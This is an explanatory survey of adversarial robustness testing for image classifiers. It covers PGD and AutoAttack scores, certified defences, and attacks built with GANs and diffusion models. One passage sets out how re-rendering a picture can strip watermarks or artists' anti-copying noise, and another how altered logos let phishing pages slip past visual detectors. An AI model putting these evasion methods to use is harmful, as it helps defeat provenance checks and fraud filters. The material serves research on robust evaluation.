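# Testing adversarial robustness against attacks made with generative models

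## Background: norm-bounded robustness tests and generative models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay correct when someone chooses or alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The usual test takes a photograph that the model labels correctly, uses an attack program to change every pixel by a tiny amount, and checks whether the model still labels it correctly. An attacker with a generative model (the technology behind image generators) can instead produce a new picture or redraw an existing one. The result need not be a slightly altered copy of another picture, so the usual test does not cover it.

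### Adversarial examples and threat models

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone made or chose so that a model gets it wrong while people still see the correct answer. A photograph too blurred for people to tell whether it shows a dog or a cat is not an adversarial example, even if the model misclassifies it.

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute with them, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The threat model usually restricts the attacker to a set of permitted inputs. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this set as all valid images within distance ε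 of the original. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly when an attacker searches that set.

### Norms and the usual limits

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write δ for the list of changes an attacker makes to them. A norm turns that list into a single size, and two norms dominate the field:

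$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, so many small changes add up. The images for which the change δ has norm at most ε form the *ball* of radius ε around the original. Under l-infinity the ball is a box, since each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. A *norm-bounded attack* can only produce images inside the ball.

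*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 128 could end up anywhere from 120 to 136, and every other value in the picture can change by as much at the same time. On ImageNet, the same red value would have to stay between 124 and 132.

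The l2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This allows a change of about 2.3 levels out of 255 in each of the 3,072 values, or a change of 127 levels in a single value. An l-infinity attack that changes every value by its limit of 8 levels has an l2 norm of about 1.74, well outside the l2 ball, so a score under one norm cannot substitute for a score under the other.

Researchers adopted these limits because the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball, so evaluators don't need people to check the labels. The exact values are conventions, but model rankings depend on them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the l-infinity limit on ImageNet and found that all ten models it ranked moved by at least two places.

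### Projected gradient descent

The ball holds too many images to check one by one, so an attack has to search it. Attacks commonly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

1. Start from the original image plus random noise that stays inside the ball.
2. Compute the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and its gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
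3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values move equally far.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the model's weights and y for the correct label:

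$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

(The name is a little misleading, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends only on the loss with its sign flipped.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a model against attacks of seven PGD steps, with a step size of 2 and a perturbation limit of 8, in units of 1/255. The same model labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after an attack with a single large step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, since a better search can only lower the measurement. Computing the exact value is generally infeasible, and Croce and colleagues note that for norm balls it is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer.

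PGD is less reliable across defences in general than early evidence suggested. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that other attacks using only gradients would do no better. Croce and Hein later traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell to zero when the same kind of search used a different loss.

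### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by the spread among the top scores, so that a model cannot flatten the gradient by inflating its confidence;
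- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that reads the model's scores and uses no gradients at all.

The first three attacks run for 100 iterations per attempt, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, so the result is a worst case for each image. Croce and Hein ran the bundle on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

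RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It admits only deterministic classifiers with usable gradients and no optimisation loop at prediction time. It also accepts results from *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Each model is ranked by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The table gives CIFAR-10 scores from the RobustBench page as of April 2026 and scores for the other two datasets from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

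| Model | l-infinity limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, top entry | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), top under AutoAttack | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, top under AutoAttack | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

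The scores in the last two rows are best read as upper bounds. Both models use MeanSparse, a component added to an already trained network. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the component lowered its score to 73.10%. Bunzel counted 186 robust models across the leaderboard's four norm-bounded tracks in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024.

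### Adversarial training and certified defences

Nearly all the high scores come from *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem inside a problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change δ in the permitted set S that most increases the model's loss on each training image, in practice with a few steps of PGD. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered images. Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training does, and the top CIFAR-10 entry was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than conventionally trained models of matching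 architecture. The set S has to be fixed before training starts, so the model learns to resist whatever changes the designer put in S.

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no input in a stated set changes the prediction. Some methods track how far the permitted changes could push each layer's output. Others, called randomised smoothing, classify many noisy copies of the input and derive a guarantee from the size of the majority. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, and the two are sometimes close. One verified CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies between them. The trade-off is low accuracy on unaltered images, only 44.73%. The proof holds only for the stated set, here the 8/255 box.

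### How generative models make images

A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce new ones that resemble them. The two families relevant here both turn random numbers into an image. The *latent* is the internal code from which the model produces the image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called a latent, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, takes a latent of 128 numbers and a second vector that specifies the class, and returns a 128-by-128-pixel image in one pass. Nearby latents tend to give similar images, so it is possible to search the latents for an image with a particular property.

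A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each of many small steps, often guided by a text prompt or class label. During training, a fixed procedure adds noise to each image step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse this process, typically by estimating the noise in a noisy image. A *latent diffusion* model does all this on compressed codes instead of pixels. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses images into these codes and converts the finished code back into pixels.

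*Inversion* starts from an existing image and finds a latent from which the model will reproduce it. With a GAN, this usually takes a search that adjusts the latent until the output matches the image, and the match may be poor if the image is unlike anything the generator can make. Diffusion models allow a more direct method, DDIM inversion, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*. It is named after a sampler, the denoising diffusion implicit model, that adds no fresh randomness as it runs. The same latent therefore always gives the same image, so one can step backwards from an image to approximately the noise that would have produced it. An attacker can then change that latent slightly and denoise again to get a variant of a particular photograph. The variant may differ from the original in texture, lighting or shape, and a limit on pixel changes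 is poorly suited to such differences.

### Three ways a generative model enters an attack

In the most direct case, the attacker generates the input. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using BigGAN and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with accuracies under AutoAttack of 42.2% to 62.3%. They took two classifiers at a time and assigned each a different label, such as lion to one and race car to the other. In each of up to 500 rounds, a search program drew 22 candidate latents, rendered them as images, scored each image by how confidently both classifiers gave their assigned labels, and shifted the next draw towards the better ones. The search needed no gradients and no starting photograph, so there was no δ to measure. The researchers did limit the length of the noise vector to 11.5, compared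 with a typical 11.3 in BigGAN's training, which kept the search near the latents used in training.

The researchers kept 1,008 images. The two classifiers disagree on every image, so at least one of them is wrong whenever the image has a correct label. Most of the images seem to have one, since the majority choice of other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. However, participants were choosing between the two assigned labels, which is easier than naming the object unprompted.

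In other cases, the generator is part of the defence. Diffusion purification, for instance, adds noise to an incoming image and removes it with a diffusion model before the image is classified. The attacker's changes may stay inside an ordinary l-infinity ball. The test is hard because the gradient that PGD needs has to be computed through a long chain of denoising steps, usually with fresh random noise on every run.

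Sometimes **the attacker re-renders a protected image** to strip its protection, rather than to fool a classifier. The protection might be a watermark (a hidden signal that shows where a picture came from) or faint noise that an artist adds so that image generators cannot learn to copy the work. The attacker passes the picture through a generative model, which redraws the visible content and may lose the faint signal. The attack succeeds if the picture remains usable and either the detector misses the watermark or a generator can learn to copy the work. The attacker may use the same operation as purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it.

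## Why norm-bounded tests miss generated inputs

A norm-bounded score describes how a model behaves on the test images and in a small region around each of them. Some arithmetic shows how small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every one of them by the full l-infinity limit of 4/255, the l2 size of the change is

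$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

and no permitted attack can go further. Now brighten the whole picture slightly by adding 0.1 to every value. The l2 size of that change is 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8, more than six times as far, and a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. (This ignores pixels that are already nearly white and cannot rise by the full 0.1.)

Most classifiers probably still classify the brighter picture correctly, but the norm-bounded score does not measure whether they do. It also does not measure whether they correctly classify a photograph that a diffusion model has redrawn with different lighting, or a picture that a GAN has generated from scratch.

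Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote the difference down as two sets. Let T be the test images, f(x) the classifier's label and o(x) the label that people would give, and leave out any image that people cannot label. The two sets are then

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \{x : \exists\, x' \in T,\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon,\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

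$$A_{\text{unrestricted}} = \{x : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

A norm-bounded attack searches for misclassified inputs within a fixed distance of an existing input. *Unrestricted adversarial examples* are inputs at any distance that the model labels wrongly but whose correct label is clear to people. They include the norm-bounded examples, along with every ordinary mistake the model would make on a new photograph. Without the distance limit, somebody has to check the labels.

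### Searching a GAN for mistakes

Song and colleagues generated such images from scratch and used them to attack defended classifiers. They used an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator g takes a class label as well as a latent z, and which includes an auxiliary classifier c that learns to recognise the classes while the GAN trains. The attacker asks the generator for one class, the source (say, a 3), and searches for a latent whose image the target classifier f assigns to another class (say, an 8). The search uses gradient descent on a loss with three terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂:

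$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}}$$

$$L_{\text{fool}} = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$$L_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \eta,\ 0\}$$

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

The first term falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. In an untargeted attack, this is whichever wrong label is currently the most likely. The second term penalises any of the m latent numbers that moves more than a tolerance η from its random starting value z⁰. Without this term, every search might end at the same image. The third term falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the source class, which should keep the 3 looking like a 3.

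In the best-known experiments, which used a collection of small handwritten digits called MNIST, Song and colleagues removed the third term by setting λ₂ to zero. Only the label they gave the generator then constrained the image's class. They therefore had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, label each image as a digit or "N/A", and they used the majority vote as the image's label. When they tested this procedure on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

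A second version of the attack also adds a little pixel noise to the generated image and optimises the noise and the latent together. Replacing the generator with a lookup of test images makes this version roughly equivalent to an ordinary norm-bounded attack like PGD.

### What 86.6% and 88.8% count

The main targets were two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. Proofs limited their error rates to 35.0% and 5.8%, respectively, for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images per digit against each classifier, without the added noise. Workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against the first classifier and 88.8% for the second.

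The second classifier's figures of 5.8% and 88.8% have different denominators, so they can't be read as a rise in its error rate. The 5.8% is the share of test digits not covered by the proof, which guarantees that no change of up to 0.1 can push the other 94.2% to a wrong label. The 88.8% measures label validity, the share of attack images to which people give the intended label, and all of those images had already fooled the classifier before any worker saw them. Whenever a search failed, the procedure drew a new starting latent and tried again, so failed searches were not counted. A classifier that gets one generated digit in a million wrong could therefore still produce a figure of 88.8% if the search ran long enough. Label validity also varies a lot by digit. Against the first classifier, workers confirmed 96.8% of the eights but only 48.3% of the ones.

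The paper also reports this rate for targeted attacks on adversarially trained models. Workers confirmed 85.2% of the images generated to attack Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 84.2% for a classifier of house numbers and 91.1% for one that classified celebrity faces as male or female. The highest published success rate for a norm-bounded attack on the MNIST network was 10.4%, but Song and colleagues note that this figure is not directly comparable with theirs.

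Their transfer experiment gives something closer to a failure rate. They took the images made against Mądry and colleagues' network, kept those that workers had confirmed, and tested other classifiers on this fixed set. Kolter and Wong's classifier labelled 84.3% of them correctly, compared with 98.2% of ordinary test digits. When the images also carried optimised pixel noise of up to 0.3, its accuracy fell to 63.0%. These losses are much smaller than a reader of the 88.8% might expect. Certification didn't seem to help, either. A network with Mądry and colleagues' architecture but ordinary training scored 95.1% on the noise-free images, better than both certified classifiers. That comparison is at best weak evidence, because the researchers had selected the images to fool an adversarially trained network, and defended models may share some of its weaknesses.

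An attacker could raise PGD's pixel limit instead of using a GAN, but in a test by Song and colleagues, the resulting images looked less natural than the GAN images. They raised the limit to 0.31 for one certified classifier and 0.2 for the other, which gave PGD success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. They then showed workers each attack image beside a real digit and asked which one was synthetic. Workers picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so workers could still often tell the GAN images from real digits.

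### The objection about threat models

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published its reviews of *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), and the third reviewer's objection applies to every test of this kind. The reviewer called the results against certified defences and adversarial training "somewhat misleading", because those methods were proposed as defences against small perturbations, and wanted the paper to acknowledge more explicitly that "this is not a fair evaluation on these defense methods".

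Song and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that their result "does not mean the original defense is broken", because they consider a different threat model. Kolter and Wong's proof covers only changes of up to 0.1 to particular digits, so no generated digit contradicts it. Whether the proof still matters depends on what someone is relying on the defence to do.

The first reviewer thought the GAN samples also looked tampered with. The reviewer added that MNIST's plain background makes PGD noise unusually easy to spot, so the comparison of how natural the images look might have come out differently on more detailed pictures.

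### What a certificate covers

A certified classifier guarantees that images near the one it receives get the same label, but not that the label is correct. The guarantee applies to any image, including one that an attacker has already altered.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which looks for a change that is large in l2 but hard to notice. It uses no generative model. Instead, it penalises roughness, overall colour shifts and differences between the red, green and blue channels, so the change is mostly a smooth pattern of lighter and darker patches. The targets included classifiers protected by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies a larger radius when more of them agree. The attack therefore pushes a whole batch of noisy copies towards the same wrong label. In one example, a smoothed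 ImageNet classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

On CIFAR-10, with smoothing noise of standard deviation 0.50, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the averages were 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones, though Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels. They point out that each certificate remains technically correct. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025, hereafter *Position*) concludes more generally that, because certificates exist for both clean and attacked inputs, having one is no evidence that an input is clean.

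The radii are also tiny compared with the change in the brightness example. The largest average radius that Ghiasi and colleagues report for natural ImageNet pictures is 1.04 in l2. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is a brightness change of 0.0027 per value, or about 0.7 on the 0–255 scale. The change that brightened the dog picture is 37 times as large.

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested a smoothed ImageNet classifier on images from StyleGAN, a GAN with separate controls for overall appearance ("style") and fine detail ("noise"). The classifier's accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with adversarial fine detail and 21.7% on images with adversarial style. Unlike Song and colleagues' headline figures, these are accuracies on a given set of images, 400 of each kind, all of cars or cats. The researchers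 seem to have built the images against an ordinary classifier and then passed them to the smoothed one, so a direct attack would probably lower accuracy further. In a wider sample of 4,800 attack images, the majority vote of three workers matched the intended label for 99.2%. Poursaeed and colleagues describe the certified defence as broken. That is too strong by Song and colleagues' own standard, because the certificate never covered these images.

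### Training on pixel noise and training on latents

A certificate applies only within a stated boundary, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't cover generated images. But some of the robustness from adversarial training might have carried over to them, if learning to ignore small adversarial noise had also made the network better at recognising objects in general.

Two groups tested this by running PGD on both pixels and latents. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained a StyleGAN on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest image the GAN could produce, so that every image had a known latent. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with generators that take a class label. The table shows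 accuracy under each attack.

| Data and training | Unaltered images | PGD on pixels | PGD on latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10, latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset, pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
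| ImageNet subset, latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| ImageNet subset, both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on pixel attacks improves robustness to latent attacks by 5 to 7 points, but training on latent attacks gives almost no protection against pixel attacks. Training on both keeps most of each benefit. The exact sizes call for some caution because a limit on latent changes has no natural scale (the CIFAR-10 experiments used 0.1 and the ImageNet ones 0.02). Xiao and colleagues also relied on the generator's class label to keep each image in its class, so some of the "errors" may be images that actually changed class.

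Networks can learn to resist generated images when training includes them. Poursaeed and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on images from Song and colleagues' attack. Its accuracy under that attack rose from 12.8% to 84.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.5% to 98.2%. This raises the question of why training on small noise doesn't produce the same resistance.

### Where the training examples lie

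One explanation is geometric. Natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which researchers often describe as a curved surface called the *image manifold*. Moving along this surface changes an image's content, such as the slant of a letter, while moving off it adds something that real images lack, such as static.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested which direction norm-bounded attacks move an image relative to the surface. They built a dataset whose surface they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked a classifier with PGD and then found the point on the surface nearest to each attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle. They found the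 same on real handwritten characters, using a cruder approximation of the surface.

High-dimensional geometry alone would produce some of this effect, because a random direction in a space of 784 pixel values is nearly perpendicular to any surface with only a few dimensions. Whatever the cause, training on PGD examples gives the network information about inputs just off the surface, but very little about inputs further along it.

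Stutz and colleagues also searched along the surface and found mistakes there, though with much more difficulty. Like ordinary test errors, these mistakes became rarer as the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, while the success rate of PGD barely changed. On this account, a latent attack is an efficient way to find ordinary mistakes, which noise training was not designed to reduce.

Xiao and colleagues derived a related result for a simplified case, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points and the classifier learns the cloud's mean and its variance in each direction. If λ is the true variance in some direction and L is a penalty that shrinks the attack as it grows, then adversarial training inflates the variance the model learns by the factor

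$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda} + \frac{1}{4}}$$

The factor is 1.02 in a direction where natural images vary a lot (say Lλ = 100) and 4 in one where they hardly vary (say Lλ = 0.5). Training therefore prepares the model for unusual values in directions where real images hardly vary, but changes almost nothing in the directions that account for most differences between real images. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that latent attacks perturb images mainly in the high-variance directions.

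The success of attacks made with generative models should be interpreted cautiously. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used data from a fully known generative process and found that attacks confined to its latent space had only limited success. Moving a long way in latent space sometimes made an image easier to classify. Perhaps a well-trained classifier makes few mistakes on images from the true data distribution, and attacks with a learned GAN succeed partly because the GAN's images are slightly unnatural.

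### Which features training suppresses

A second explanation is that adversarial training discourages the use of some cues much more than others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) attributes to Ilyas and colleagues the view that classifiers rely partly on signals that predict the label well but that people can't perceive. Small noise can flip these signals, so adversarial training discourages their use. It gives the network much less reason to stop relying on a visible but irrelevant cue, such as background colour, because noise of 4 levels in 255 can hardly change it.

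The evidence in the generative setting is mostly visual. Lin and colleagues subtracted original images from attacked ones and saw fine, high-frequency patterns for pixel attacks and changes to meaningful parts of the object for latent attacks. Making networks fail took stronger fine patterns if they were trained on pixel attacks, and stronger changes to the content if they were trained on latent attacks.

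The two kinds of change can occur together. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that some attacks that supposedly edit only visible attributes also seem to add imperceptible noise. This was clearest in tests with JPEG compression, which mainly affects faint noise and leaves visible edits alone. A model could therefore improve against a generative attack just by learning to resist this noise, which might explain some of the small carry-over in the table.

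### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues offer a third explanation, which starts from everything a network accepts as a member of a class. They began with random noise, adjusted it by gradient ascent until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it was, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of dimensions the resulting images occupy, using a formula called the participation ratio:

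$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here the λ's are the variances along the principal directions of the set. If k directions share the variance equally, d equals k.

For an ordinary network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts exponentially more images as cats than people would. The researchers call this *exponential misalignment*. They argue that it also explains norm-bounded attacks, because if the "cat" region fills nearly all of the space, every picture of a truck is close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, d fell as robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose, but it was still around 250 for the most robust ones.

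Their toy model suggests why a norm-bounded score might not reflect the region that remains. If the region is a wide d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance to it from a random image is about (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072, this is about 470 if the region has 250 dimensions and 510 if it has 10. A distance-based test would hardly distinguish the two, even though the larger region contains vastly more images. Real networks' regions are surely not ellipsoids, so this is only an illustration.

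Salvatore and colleagues' results bear only indirectly on generative attacks, because nearly all the images they sampled look like noise. People can't give them a correct label, so they are not unrestricted adversarial examples. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable dogs, horses and deer, and only for the classes with the lowest dimensions. The results show that noise training leaves a huge range of inputs uncontrolled, but not how many of those inputs a person would recognise as something else. Reznik and colleagues' BigGAN pictures give more direct evidence on that point, because pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed about images that people sorted fairly consistently.

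## Deciding whether a robustness claim calls for generative attacks

Researchers agree that norm-bounded scores don't measure robustness to generated images, but they disagree on whether a defence should be tested on such images. Some say a test should match what attackers can do, which is much more than add faint noise. Others say a test needs limits to mean anything, and that it is unfair to fail a defence for not stopping attacks it was never designed to stop. Most of this dispute depends on which attacks the robustness claim covers.

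### What attackers may submit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the main case for broader tests in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They sorted attackers by what each attacker is free to submit and looked for a real system that fitted each type.

| Type of attack | What the input must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Look identical to an input the attacker was handed | None found |
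| Content-preserving perturbation | Show the same content as a given input, however altered | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | Seem real to a person | Getting past a face-recognition blocklist while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Deliver some payload, in any form | Spam images, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone |

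The survey covered well over fifty defence papers, and nearly all of them gave the attacker a random image and a norm limit. That setup most closely matches the first row of the table, the only row without a convincing example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but the survey found no case that strictly required it. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, and a spammer draws the image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.

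Generative attacks fit the three middle rows. Re-rendering a photograph preserves its content, and generating a new one can produce an image that looks real or carries a payload.

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether an attacker would use machine learning at all. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which needs no expertise and works in any light. The same objection applies to a stop sign redrawn by a diffusion model.

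### Evidence on real attackers

The best evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Visual detectors compare a page with stored logos and screenshots, and flag it if it looks like a known brand's page but has the wrong address. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven such detectors on real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. Six of them ran on the full collection of about 451,000 pages and, on average, missed 38.6% of even those pages that imitated a brand on the detectors' reference list.

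Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and found 13 kinds of visible change to logos. One page showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different font. Others recoloured the logo or left it out, which defeats a detector that works by recognising logos.

Some of these misses were probably not attempts at evasion. Adding newer logos to the reference list raised one detector's success rate on known brands from 74.5% to 88.0%, so some of the pages it had missed may have just copied the brand's current logo.

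Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reached a similar conclusion with data from a security company. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing samples. The researchers judged the vast majority to be unlike anything in the training set, and the few others they examined closely used decades-old tricks. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no attack that used gradients.

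That absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because faint noise is hard to notice afterwards, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a negative. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites the lack of any concrete case.

Phishing pages also have to fool a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, took real phishing pages that a commercial detector had been too unsure about to block and showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, and participants easily spotted the poorly made ones, but a few well-made pages deceived nearly everyone. A generative model could help a phisher here because it can produce many variants that still look right. Ji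 and colleagues cite a research attack that used diffusion to make adversarial logos.

None of these three phishing studies reports a criminal searching a generative model's outputs for ones that a detector misclassifies. But their data end in July 2023, and image generators have become much better and cheaper since then.

Other researchers doubt that adversarial examples of any kind matter much in practice. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are hard to build and deploy, and that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and listed reasons to discount them. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics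 had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

The evidence strongly supports testing large, visible changes, but only weakly supports making them with a generative model. Someone testing a phishing filter should start with capital letters and missing logos. A generative attack is worth adding if it finds failures that these miss, or finds the same ones with less human work. Human work matters as well as the number of queries. In a 2021 anti-phishing evasion contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the winners needed only 320 queries to the detector but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

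### What a result on a small set proves

The second argument for including generative attacks is that a general claim of robustness covers more than the perturbations in a norm ball. Passing a norm-bounded test therefore can't establish the claim, although failing one can refute it under certain conditions.

Let S(x) be the set of images that an attacker may submit in place of test image x, and let R(S) be the share of test images for which the model labels everything in S(x) correctly. If a small set A(x) lies inside a larger set B(x) for every test image, then

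$$R(B) \le R(A)$$

because any mistake in the small set is also a mistake in the larger one. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the 8/255 limit. Against an attacker who may submit any of those images and others besides, its true robust accuracy is at most 73.71%. It could be anywhere from there down to zero.

This also gives a check on an evaluation. Suppose a tester gives the attacker more freedom and the measured accuracy rises to 85%. The model has not become more robust, so the attack must have missed some of the model's mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues call this *hardness inversion* and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

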